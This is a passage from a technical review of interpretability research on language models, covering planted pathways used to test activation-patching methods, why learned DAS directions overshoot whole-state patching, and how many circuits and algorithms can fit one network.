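Liu and Chen measured u·x on every benchmark prompt and set the threshold slightly above the maximum. The unit is therefore exactly zero on those prompts, and the model behaves as before. If an intervention pushes u·x over the threshold, the unit fires and shifts the model towards one of the answers. They added 24 such units at a time, half in directions where natural activations vary a lot and half in directions where they hardly vary.

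There were four kinds of pathways. "Silent" pathways write directly to the output. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways spread the same drive over 64 neurons. "In-range" pathways use 128 neurons but keep each one within its usual range, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

Liu and Chen know the correct label for every intervention because they can turn the planted pathways off. They repeat each intervention with the planted units off, and if a successful result reverses, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong pathway. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-state patching, mean-difference patching at various strengths, and several forms of DAS.

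### Distance does not reveal the wrong route

An obvious way to detect a hidden pathway is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success through a hidden pathway above a random success through the normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

On the gender task, two standard distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every kind of pathway: the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the closest ones. Scores below 0.5 mean that interventions that succeeded through the wrong pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the natural pathway. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking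 change alter the decision, whereas a change that works through the natural pathway often has to be larger.

The distances helped somewhat to identify interventions that the planted pathways dominated when the comparison included unsuccessful interventions, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers usually want to interpret successful ones. A third distance, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Among successful interventions, its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task.

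*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance is above 2, and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also had a large enough effect. Nearly all successful interventions have large effects, so whether they get this label depends mostly on the distance, which Liu and Chen's results suggest is unreliable for such interventions.

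### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the intervention. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its values at the final token, ignoring the most extreme 0.1 percent at either end.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer and its margin, meaning the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.
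3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for natural runs with the same answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the effects of earlier clamping.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts.

In a hypothetical example, an intervention produces "she" with a margin of 4, clamping lowers the margin to 1, and a typical margin is 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so abnormal neuron values contributed an amount equal to a typical margin. A change confined to the null space scores zero, however far it moves activations from their natural values, because it affects no later neurons. The test can be run without knowing where the pathways are.

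The AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which are the cases the test was built for. The test is almost circular for silent pathways, because the planted units are always zero in natural runs and clamping switches them off. Liu and Chen therefore treat the three kinds as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are a harder case because each neuron's activation stays within its usual range. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards combinations found in similar natural runs. This raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the score was only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task and 0.57 on GPT-2's.

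The figures for any single configuration are unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on different hardware, wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of clamping from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations and random seeds varied much less.

### DAS and planted shortcuts

When DAS was trained on the gender task in a model with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successful interventions got more than half of their margin from those pathways. DAS follows whatever lowers its training loss fastest, and the planted pathways were easier to use than the model's own. A high IIA would therefore not have been evidence about the model's natural mechanism.

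But the percentage depends heavily on the alternatives. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, it was at most 7 percent in GPT-2, 17 to 26 percent in the smaller Pythia model, and 46 to 76 percent in the two largest models. On the gender task with in-range pathways, it was 6 to 25 percent. Liu and Chen also chose how strong to make the planted units, so none of these numbers is an estimate of how often DAS goes wrong in an ordinary model.

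A direction learned on an unmodified model can be sound at normal strength but still activate a new pathway when applied more strongly. Liu and Chen used DAS to learn directions before planting any pathways, then applied them at up to four times normal strength with the pathways present. On the gender task in the Pythia models, the silent, hijack and distributed pathways dominated in 39 to 63 percent of the successful interventions.

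They also ran a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction learned in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. If the natural signal lies in the excluded directions, restricted DAS should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples with the same three kinds of pathway, and the pathways dominated at least three quarters of those successes.

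A penalty for abnormal activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS considerably. In GPT-2, it cut the share of pathway-dominated successes from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty applies to the activity that the patch causes, whereas the loss of Grant and colleagues applies to the patched activation itself. Restricted DAS could not use the natural route, so the penalty could make its false successes rarer without turning them into genuine ones. At least 92 percent of the remaining successes on the gender task still came from the three kinds of pathway.

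### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show that this kind of error can happen. To see whether it also happens without planted pathways, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successes with a score above 1. They added the Mary-and-John task for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

The standard methods (whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS) exceeded the threshold in at most 0.8 percent of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and never in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that networks spread a signal over many directions, so a search that cannot use the main ones may still find a part of the signal that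 the network normally uses.

Qwen was the exception. On the agreement task, about 30 percent of restricted DAS successes scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four), as did 12 to 14 percent on the gender task. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20. The neurons involved are active on ordinary inputs, unlike the dormant h₂, but the intervention drove them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no off switch to confirm them and later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6 percent of agreement examples in Qwen.

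The low rates elsewhere are only limited evidence against hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-route successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range ones. If real hidden pathways consist of unusual combinations of ordinary values, the test would have missed nearly all of them. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models only every second MLP layer, so it cannot detect a pathway that runs through attention or other token positions.

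The test probably doesn't cover the GPT-2 case that began the dispute either. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found was inside an MLP, whereas Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream. The MLP direction also affected the output largely by changing where the name mover heads attend, and the test does not clamp attention heads.

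## Learned interventions that change the output more than the network itself does

In GPT-2's residual stream, patching one learned direction removed more of Mary's lead over John than patching the whole activation that contains it. This is odd, because the whole activation carries everything the source run computed at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in other published results and asked how much of such an effect comes from the network and how much from the method that learned the direction.

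### Two published examples

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used DAS to learn a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b from short positive and negative film reviews. They scored each patch by how far it moved the logit difference between a positive and a negative ending, where 100 percent means as far as swapping the review itself. The DAS direction scored 109.8 percent, whereas patching the whole activation at every position of a layer scores exactly 100 percent, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the source run.

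The other example is *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". *CausalGym* measured how much each method's patch raised the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. In Pythia models of nine sizes, DAS's median score was two to three times that of whole-state patching.

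Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS scored higher partly because of its flexibility. They repeated the tasks with the answers replaced by the unrelated words "dog" and "give", and subtracted the scores on these control tasks from the original scores. In the largest model, DAS had scored 9.95 and linear probes 3.42, but after the subtraction DAS scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79. A control task can show that a method is too flexible, but it does not measure how large an effect the network itself produces at a given site.

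Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran both experiments. Their score for the sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b was 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85 to 137, so the published excess over 100 percent could be due to chance. For CausalGym, they found that the released code passed the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the order in the five smallest models, the score for the difference of means rose to almost exactly that of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much, so its excess was not due to the error.

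### The effects of perpendicular parts add up

Let z be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation. A small change δ in the activation changes z by about w·δ. Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect on z is w·Δ to first order.

Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds only (d·Δ)d. Its effect is therefore

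e(d) = (d·Δ)(d·w).

We can split Δ along a full set of perpendicular directions d, as many as the activation has coordinates. The pieces (d·Δ)d add up to Δ, so their effects on the output add up to w·Δ. One piece can have a larger effect than Δ itself only if the other pieces together move the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose that w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, 3).

| Patch | Added to the activation | Effect on z |
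|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Along w | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the best direction, (0.81, 0.58) | (2.08, 1.50) | 2.08 |
| Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.58, 0.81) | (−1.08, 1.50) | −1.08 |

Only the first coordinate affects the output, and the two inputs differ by 1 in that coordinate. The best direction tilts towards the second coordinate, where they differ by 3, and turns some of that difference into movement along the first. The first coordinate therefore moves by 2.08, whereas changing the input moves it by only 1. The other direction has a negative effect only because it cancels the excess, so the network need not contain a mechanism that opposes the answer.

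The largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

where ‖w‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. A direction halfway between w and Δ achieves it. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole. This ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees whole-state patching has no effect, but the best direction still does, which is the form of the dormant-pathway explanation.

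The copying network with three hidden units has the same angle as the example, about 72 degrees. The direction that combined h₁ and h₂ had no more effect than the whole activation, whereas the best direction would have 2.08 times that effect. A direction can therefore be illusory in the sense of Makelov and colleagues without having a larger effect than the whole activation, and it can have a larger effect without involving a unit that is dormant on every input.

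In practice, a researcher uses one direction for many pairs of inputs, so the average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect a single direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of patching the whole state. These results are first-order because they treat w as constant during the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

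### The training objective picks a point in the range

The effect of a learned direction depends on the training objective, within the limits set by the network and the inputs. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model assigns to the source's answer. This loss reaches zero only when p is 1, even if the unpatched model assigns that answer a much lower probability on the source input.

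Suppose there are only two possible answers and z is −0.5 on the base. In the example above, whole-state patching raises z to 0.5, which gives the source's answer a probability of 0.62 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.47. The best direction raises z to 1.58 and the probability to 0.83, so the loss falls to 0.19 even though the effect overshoots that of whole-state patching. A squared error, (effect − 1)², is zero for whole-state patching and 1.17 for the best direction. The logit-difference objective of Tigges and colleagues has no target, so a larger effect is always better.

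Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with each loss on up to 90 tasks in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final state, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. Everything that affects the next token passes through it, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. They call this the total effect, T.

DAS trained with cross-entropy had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T depending on the model. When the loss was instead squared error with T as the target, and training started from the same initial directions, the effect differed from T by a median of 3 percent. Only the loss had changed, so this is good evidence that cross-entropy caused most of the excess.

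The geometry also predicted the largest effect DAS could have. On tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that determines the answer was 79.7 degrees. The angle, computed before training, predicted the best single direction's effect with a median error of 2 to 6 percent in each of the thirteen models whose logits have no upper limit. The best effect, as a multiple of T, grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes, it increased by 24 percent in the Pythia family, 30 percent in Qwen2.5 and 41 percent in Llama.

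The exceptions also fit this explanation. In one group of tasks, the base's answer was always "ever", and the models gave it a median probability below 0.01. Lowering an already improbable answer hardly reduces cross-entropy, so DAS fell well short of the largest available effect and sometimes stayed below T. In a version of the Mary-and-John task with twenty names, no single direction worked well for every pair of names, and the best effect was below T. When DAS learned 16 directions at once, the effect exceeded T in this task too.

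In the version of the Mary-and-John task with only two names, DAS still exceeded T on unseen sentence templates in all 13 models tested. Testing on held-out data shows whether a direction fits accidental features of the training examples, but an overshoot that affects every input in the same way also appears on new inputs.

### Sites inside the network

At most sites, whole-state patching has a smaller effect than T because the output also depends on other token positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured its effect, G, at each site. Their running example is a review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review has a negative adjective and verb instead. Patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, whereas the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T.

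They mapped 78 tasks in six models of up to 1 billion parameters, leaving out a few maps with too little data. DAS significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach, or about 90 percent.

A site may matter only together with another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that responds only if both A and B are active. Copying A alone from the source run then has no effect, even though C depends on A. To allow for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer and recorded what the site added. They call the better of the two results G*.

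At 4,300 sites, G* was not significantly above zero but DAS still moved the answer towards the source's. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. At most of these sites the upper confidence limit for G* was also tiny, with a median of 0.001 T, so noise in the whole-state patching measurements does not fully explain the result.

### Effects that run through attention

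A learned direction can also change how strongly later tokens attend to the patched site. Suppose a head at the last token gives the site an attention weight of 0.01. A patch must increase the head's score for the site by log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, to raise that weight to about one half.

Let a be the gradient of that score. Whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, which is zero if the head does not respond to the difference between the inputs. Patching along the best single direction changes it by ½(a·Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖), by the same geometry as before. If a·Δ is 0 and ‖a‖‖Δ‖ is 12, the score rises by 6, and the last token's attention weight on the patched site rises from 0.01 to about 0.80.

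To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the base run. The effect of DAS at "cherished" fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58 percent of the excess over G but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, it removed 75 percent of the DAS effect.

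The formula explains how attention can rise, but it predicts poorly where this happens. It covers only the first layer that reads the site, and in the "cherished" example the main rise came in a later layer. It predicted where DAS would work through attention no better than simple measures such as the size of Δ did.

### Matching the source run's output

Cross-entropy treats the source's answer as certain. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, replaced that target with the whole distribution of next-token probabilities in the source run. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argue that objectives which maximise the probability of an answer make steering prone to overfitting. Their method, CDAS, keeps the DAS swap but minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

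½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q),

where p is the patched model's distribution, q is the source run's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only when p and q are identical. If the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.70 and "great" 0.30, a patch that raises "terrible" to 0.99 has a divergence of about 0.10, while one that stops at 0.70 has none. Cross-entropy would prefer the first patch.

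In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments at the final state, the median effect of CDAS ranged from 0.91 T to 1.06 T across models. Individual results varied much more, from −0.15 T to 1.95 T, because the divergence depends on the whole vocabulary and not only on the two answers.

CDAS helps less inside the network because its target is still the complete output of the source run, even at a site that normally contributes only a small part of the difference. At 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where G* was not significantly positive, CDAS found a direction that moved the answer towards the source's. Cross-entropy found one at 4,300 of these sites, and squared error with T as its target found one at 4,354. When the target was each site's own G, squared error produced effects close to G. A replacement for cross-entropy therefore also needs a target that is right for the site.

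Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, also take their targets from the unmodified model. The researcher lists the possible answers, and the method uses the probabilities the model gives them on the source input. For these targets, cross-entropy splits into two parts. One compares how the probability is divided among the listed answers, and the other is −log Z, where Z is their total probability. If a model gives one of four listed answers 0.70 and the others 0.05 each, Z is 0.85. The second part keeps pushing Z toward 1, even if the unmodified model never gives the list that much probability. Muratore and Mathis dropped this part in most of their experiments, which removes one pressure to overshoot. The rest of the target still comes from the complete source run, as in CDAS.

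### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure G*, with a confidence interval. At the final state, or when patching every position of a layer, it equals T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
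3. If G* is not reliably above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair at a site and no gradients. The table gives their results, with all effects expressed as multiples of T, for the film review and, in the last row, for a second text, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

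| Site | G* | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

In the first row, DAS has a smaller effect than G*. This is not evidence against the direction, because the learned patch changes only one site, and that site may contribute more when another region changes with it. The final-state result shows that an excess can be large without involving attention.

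The check supports some published maps of how information moves through a model. Arora and colleagues used DAS effects in Pythia-1b to infer how the model decides that "any" can follow a sentence beginning with "No". The information seemed to move from "No" to a later "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching showed the same path. But DAS also reported effects of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. Those DAS effects do not show that the model still relied on "No" in those layers.

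An accuracy score such as IIA can hide these differences, because once whole-state patching produces the right answer on every test pair, a stronger patch cannot improve the score. At the final state, both methods had perfect accuracy in 317 of the cases where DAS exceeded T.

### Whether a larger effect can be genuine

Each effect is measured by running the model, so the comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on the first-order theory. The theory is needed to explain and predict the excess. It works well at the final state, except in Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits with a curved function. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mainly through attention.

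Whole-state patching is a less obvious reference. Muratore and Mathis call it "a rather crude baseline" because an activation carries many variables at once. If a test requires a patch to change a city's continent but not its language, whole-state patching will fail because it copies both. The size of its effect on the continent is still a useful reference, but its failure on the combined test is little evidence about whether the site carries the continent.

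Whole-state patching, which involves no training, can also exceed T. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions together moved the sentiment answer by about 120 percent of T at two layers. The patched run mixed states from two inputs and moved the answer further than either input would have. G is therefore the effect of installing a real activation in an artificial context, not a direct measurement of what happens in an ordinary run. G* also includes at most one other region, so it misses any effect that requires three regions to change together.

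A network may also contain parts that oppose each other. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that the two GPT-2 heads that counteract the name movers noticeably hurt performance on the Mary-and-John task. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving out such negative components can make a patch appear to restore more than the full performance. In that case, the excess would come from the network itself.

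The additive formula cannot distinguish this case from an overshoot that the objective created. Let w be (2, −1) and Δ be (1, 1), and suppose that the coordinates are two separate features. The first raises z by 2 and the second lowers it by 1, so the whole effect is 1. Patching the first feature alone gives 2, which seems legitimate. But the angle between w and Δ and the product ‖w‖‖Δ‖ are the same as in the earlier example, so the two examples are identical apart from a rotation and a rescaling that leave all effects unchanged. Determining whether the excess comes from a real opposing feature requires independent evidence that the features are separate.

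Different inputs can provide such evidence. If the two features are separate, patching the whole state, which involves no learning, should give an effect of 2 for a pair of inputs that differs only in the first feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a related test on CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the base and source often differed in the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"). They built new pairs that changed only the number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. An opposing effect of the noun therefore did not explain why DAS exceeded T, although some other feature of plural words could have.

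An excess does not prove that a direction is wrong, either. The direction learned in GPT-2's residual stream had an excess, but it also closely matched what the name movers read, which is better evidence for it than its large effect. For someone who only wants to control the output, the excess may even be useful, since it shows that the model can be pushed further than the source input would.

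## Many algorithms and circuits that fit one network

Researchers can test only a few of the possible explanations of a language model, but nearly all the possible explanations of a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks trained on simple logical functions. Almost every network had many explanations that passed the standard tests.

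Their main example is an MLP that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The MLP has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm and the places in the network where its steps happen. Researchers can look for either one first.

In the where-then-what strategy, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then try to determine what each of its neurons computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit of the XOR network on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They called the circuits that made no mistakes perfect, and went through each of these layer by layer, listing the logic gates that each neuron could stand for. A gate fits a neuron if some cut-off on the neuron's activation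 separates the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0.

The what-then-where strategy starts with a candidate algorithm, such as "(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)", and then searches for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. Here, a mapping from neurons to variables counted as perfect only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 percent. The count included only "minimal" mappings, those whose activation ranges no other mapping extended, so that variants of one mapping were not counted separately.

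Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one is more detailed or they concern different behaviours. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour and the search strategy. They then called two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### One network with three readings

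An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. It computes

H₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and H₂ = 2x₁ + x₂,

G₁ = ReLU((H₁ + H₂)/3) and G₂ = ReLU((H₁ + H₂)/3 − 1),

and its output is G₁ − 2G₂, which counts as True above 0.5.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | G₁ | G₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
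| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

H₁ is x₁ OR x₂ with a cut-off at 0.5, a copy of x₂ at 1.5, and x₁ AND x₂ at 2.5. The same cut-offs turn H₂ into OR, a copy of x₁, and AND. Of the nine combinations, six fail because they merge inputs that the next layer has to distinguish. The other three fit every row of the table. In one, the first layer stores the two inputs and the second layer computes OR and AND. In the other two, one of H₁ and H₂ computes OR, the other computes AND, and the second layer copies the results.

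Interventions can separate these readings. Copying H₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 0) gives an output of 1/3, which is False. This is the expected answer if H₁ stores x₂, which is 0 in both inputs, but if H₁ computes OR, the answer should be True. Over all sixteen swaps of H₁, the first reading predicts the answer 14 times and each of the others 11 times. All three readings fit the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly, but none is a perfect causal match.

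Méloux and colleagues based the circuit interpretations on ordinary validation inputs, whereas the mappings in their other search had to pass intervention tests. This difference affects how much we can conclude from the counts.

### The counts for XOR

The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with each algorithm fitting perfectly in more than one place. These mappings are the stronger evidence of non-identifiability. A researcher who tried only one of the algorithms would have obtained an IIA of 100 percent and had no reason to look further.

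The total includes variants of the same mechanism. If six connections can be deleted in any combination without changing an answer, a single working core produces 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

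### Larger networks, more tasks and images of digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks trained on a single logic gate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 percent of the network.

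Some of this growth comes from the larger search space. A network with two neurons per hidden layer has 10 connections, which form about a thousand possible subsets. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections and about a trillion possible subsets.

Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. This may be because a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each one. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more neurons, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

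In a less artificial case, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and three small layers before the output. They could not enumerate its circuits, so they cut the network in two and searched the last part, which has 21 connections, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the intact first part, so the whole network has at least as many. But these circuits differ only in the last 21 connections, so we learn little from them about how many ways there are to explain the much larger part that processes the image.

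### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on how often words appear in the models' training text, or from a mixture of all four. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so there was little reason to expect a separate mechanism for each band.

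They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in each model, which produced 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, overlap averaged 37 percent for circuits from different bands and only 39 percent for circuits from different samples of the same band, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialisation. Frequency made a small, statistically reliable difference, but most of the variation came from running the extraction again.

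Bayat Makou and colleagues treat structurally different circuits as the same mechanism if each works on the other's inputs, no band depends on connections unique to it, and the model's internal states can be exchanged between bands. The circuits largely met the first criterion. In the four larger models, they averaged 88 to 96 percent accuracy on their own band and 86 to 95 percent on the others. The connections that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of this accuracy.

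To test the second condition, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. These gains are weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than they seem. In every model, the gain on the band itself equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added set included every connection outside the core, even those that several bands share, in which case the test's design would account for part of the high transfer.

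For the third condition, they copied the whole activation at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time, and patches between bands worked as well as patches within a band. However, the best layer to patch was often near the end of the network, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the last token's activation already largely determines the answer. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same way across bands, but it is weaker evidence that earlier layers compute it in the same way.

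In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the other circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but the asymmetry ran the other way in four of the five models. This makes it less likely that rare words have their own mechanism.

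The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections left out during extraction, so a very incomplete circuit can look almost perfect. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model.

### A task with two known routes

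A finding of no difference is convincing only if the same tests can detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determined which of two rules applied. The model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt's other examples and answer from a table memorised in training.

Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs from those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before they extracted any circuits, that the two rules depended on different components.

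The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for repeated extractions under one rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can evidently detect separate routes when one runs through attention and the other through MLPs. Two algorithms that use the same heads in different ways would be harder to tell apart. The study does not cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

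The study also leaves open whether the many XOR explanations are different mechanisms. All 85 perfect circuits would pass a transfer test, since each answers every input correctly. Passing shows that the circuits produce the same outputs, but two circuits can compute the same function in different steps.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define equivalence between interpretations at the level of the algorithm. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them ask whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is.

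Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so one test of whether two networks share an algorithm uses a sample of implementations. To generate the sample, researchers find the circuit for the task in the first network and alter components outside it, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the first network's original activations are closer to those of its altered version or to those of the second network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the altered version should not be consistently closer.

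Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. If s is the number of times that a network is at least as close to its own altered version, then after n rounds the score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose there are ten rounds and therefore twenty comparisons. If each network is closer to its own version in every comparison, s is 20 and the congruity is 0. If this happens in half of the comparisons, s is 10 and the congruity is 1.

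Sun and Toneva tested the method on six transformers they wrote by hand, so that the correct answers were known. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, in different ways, and two count to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

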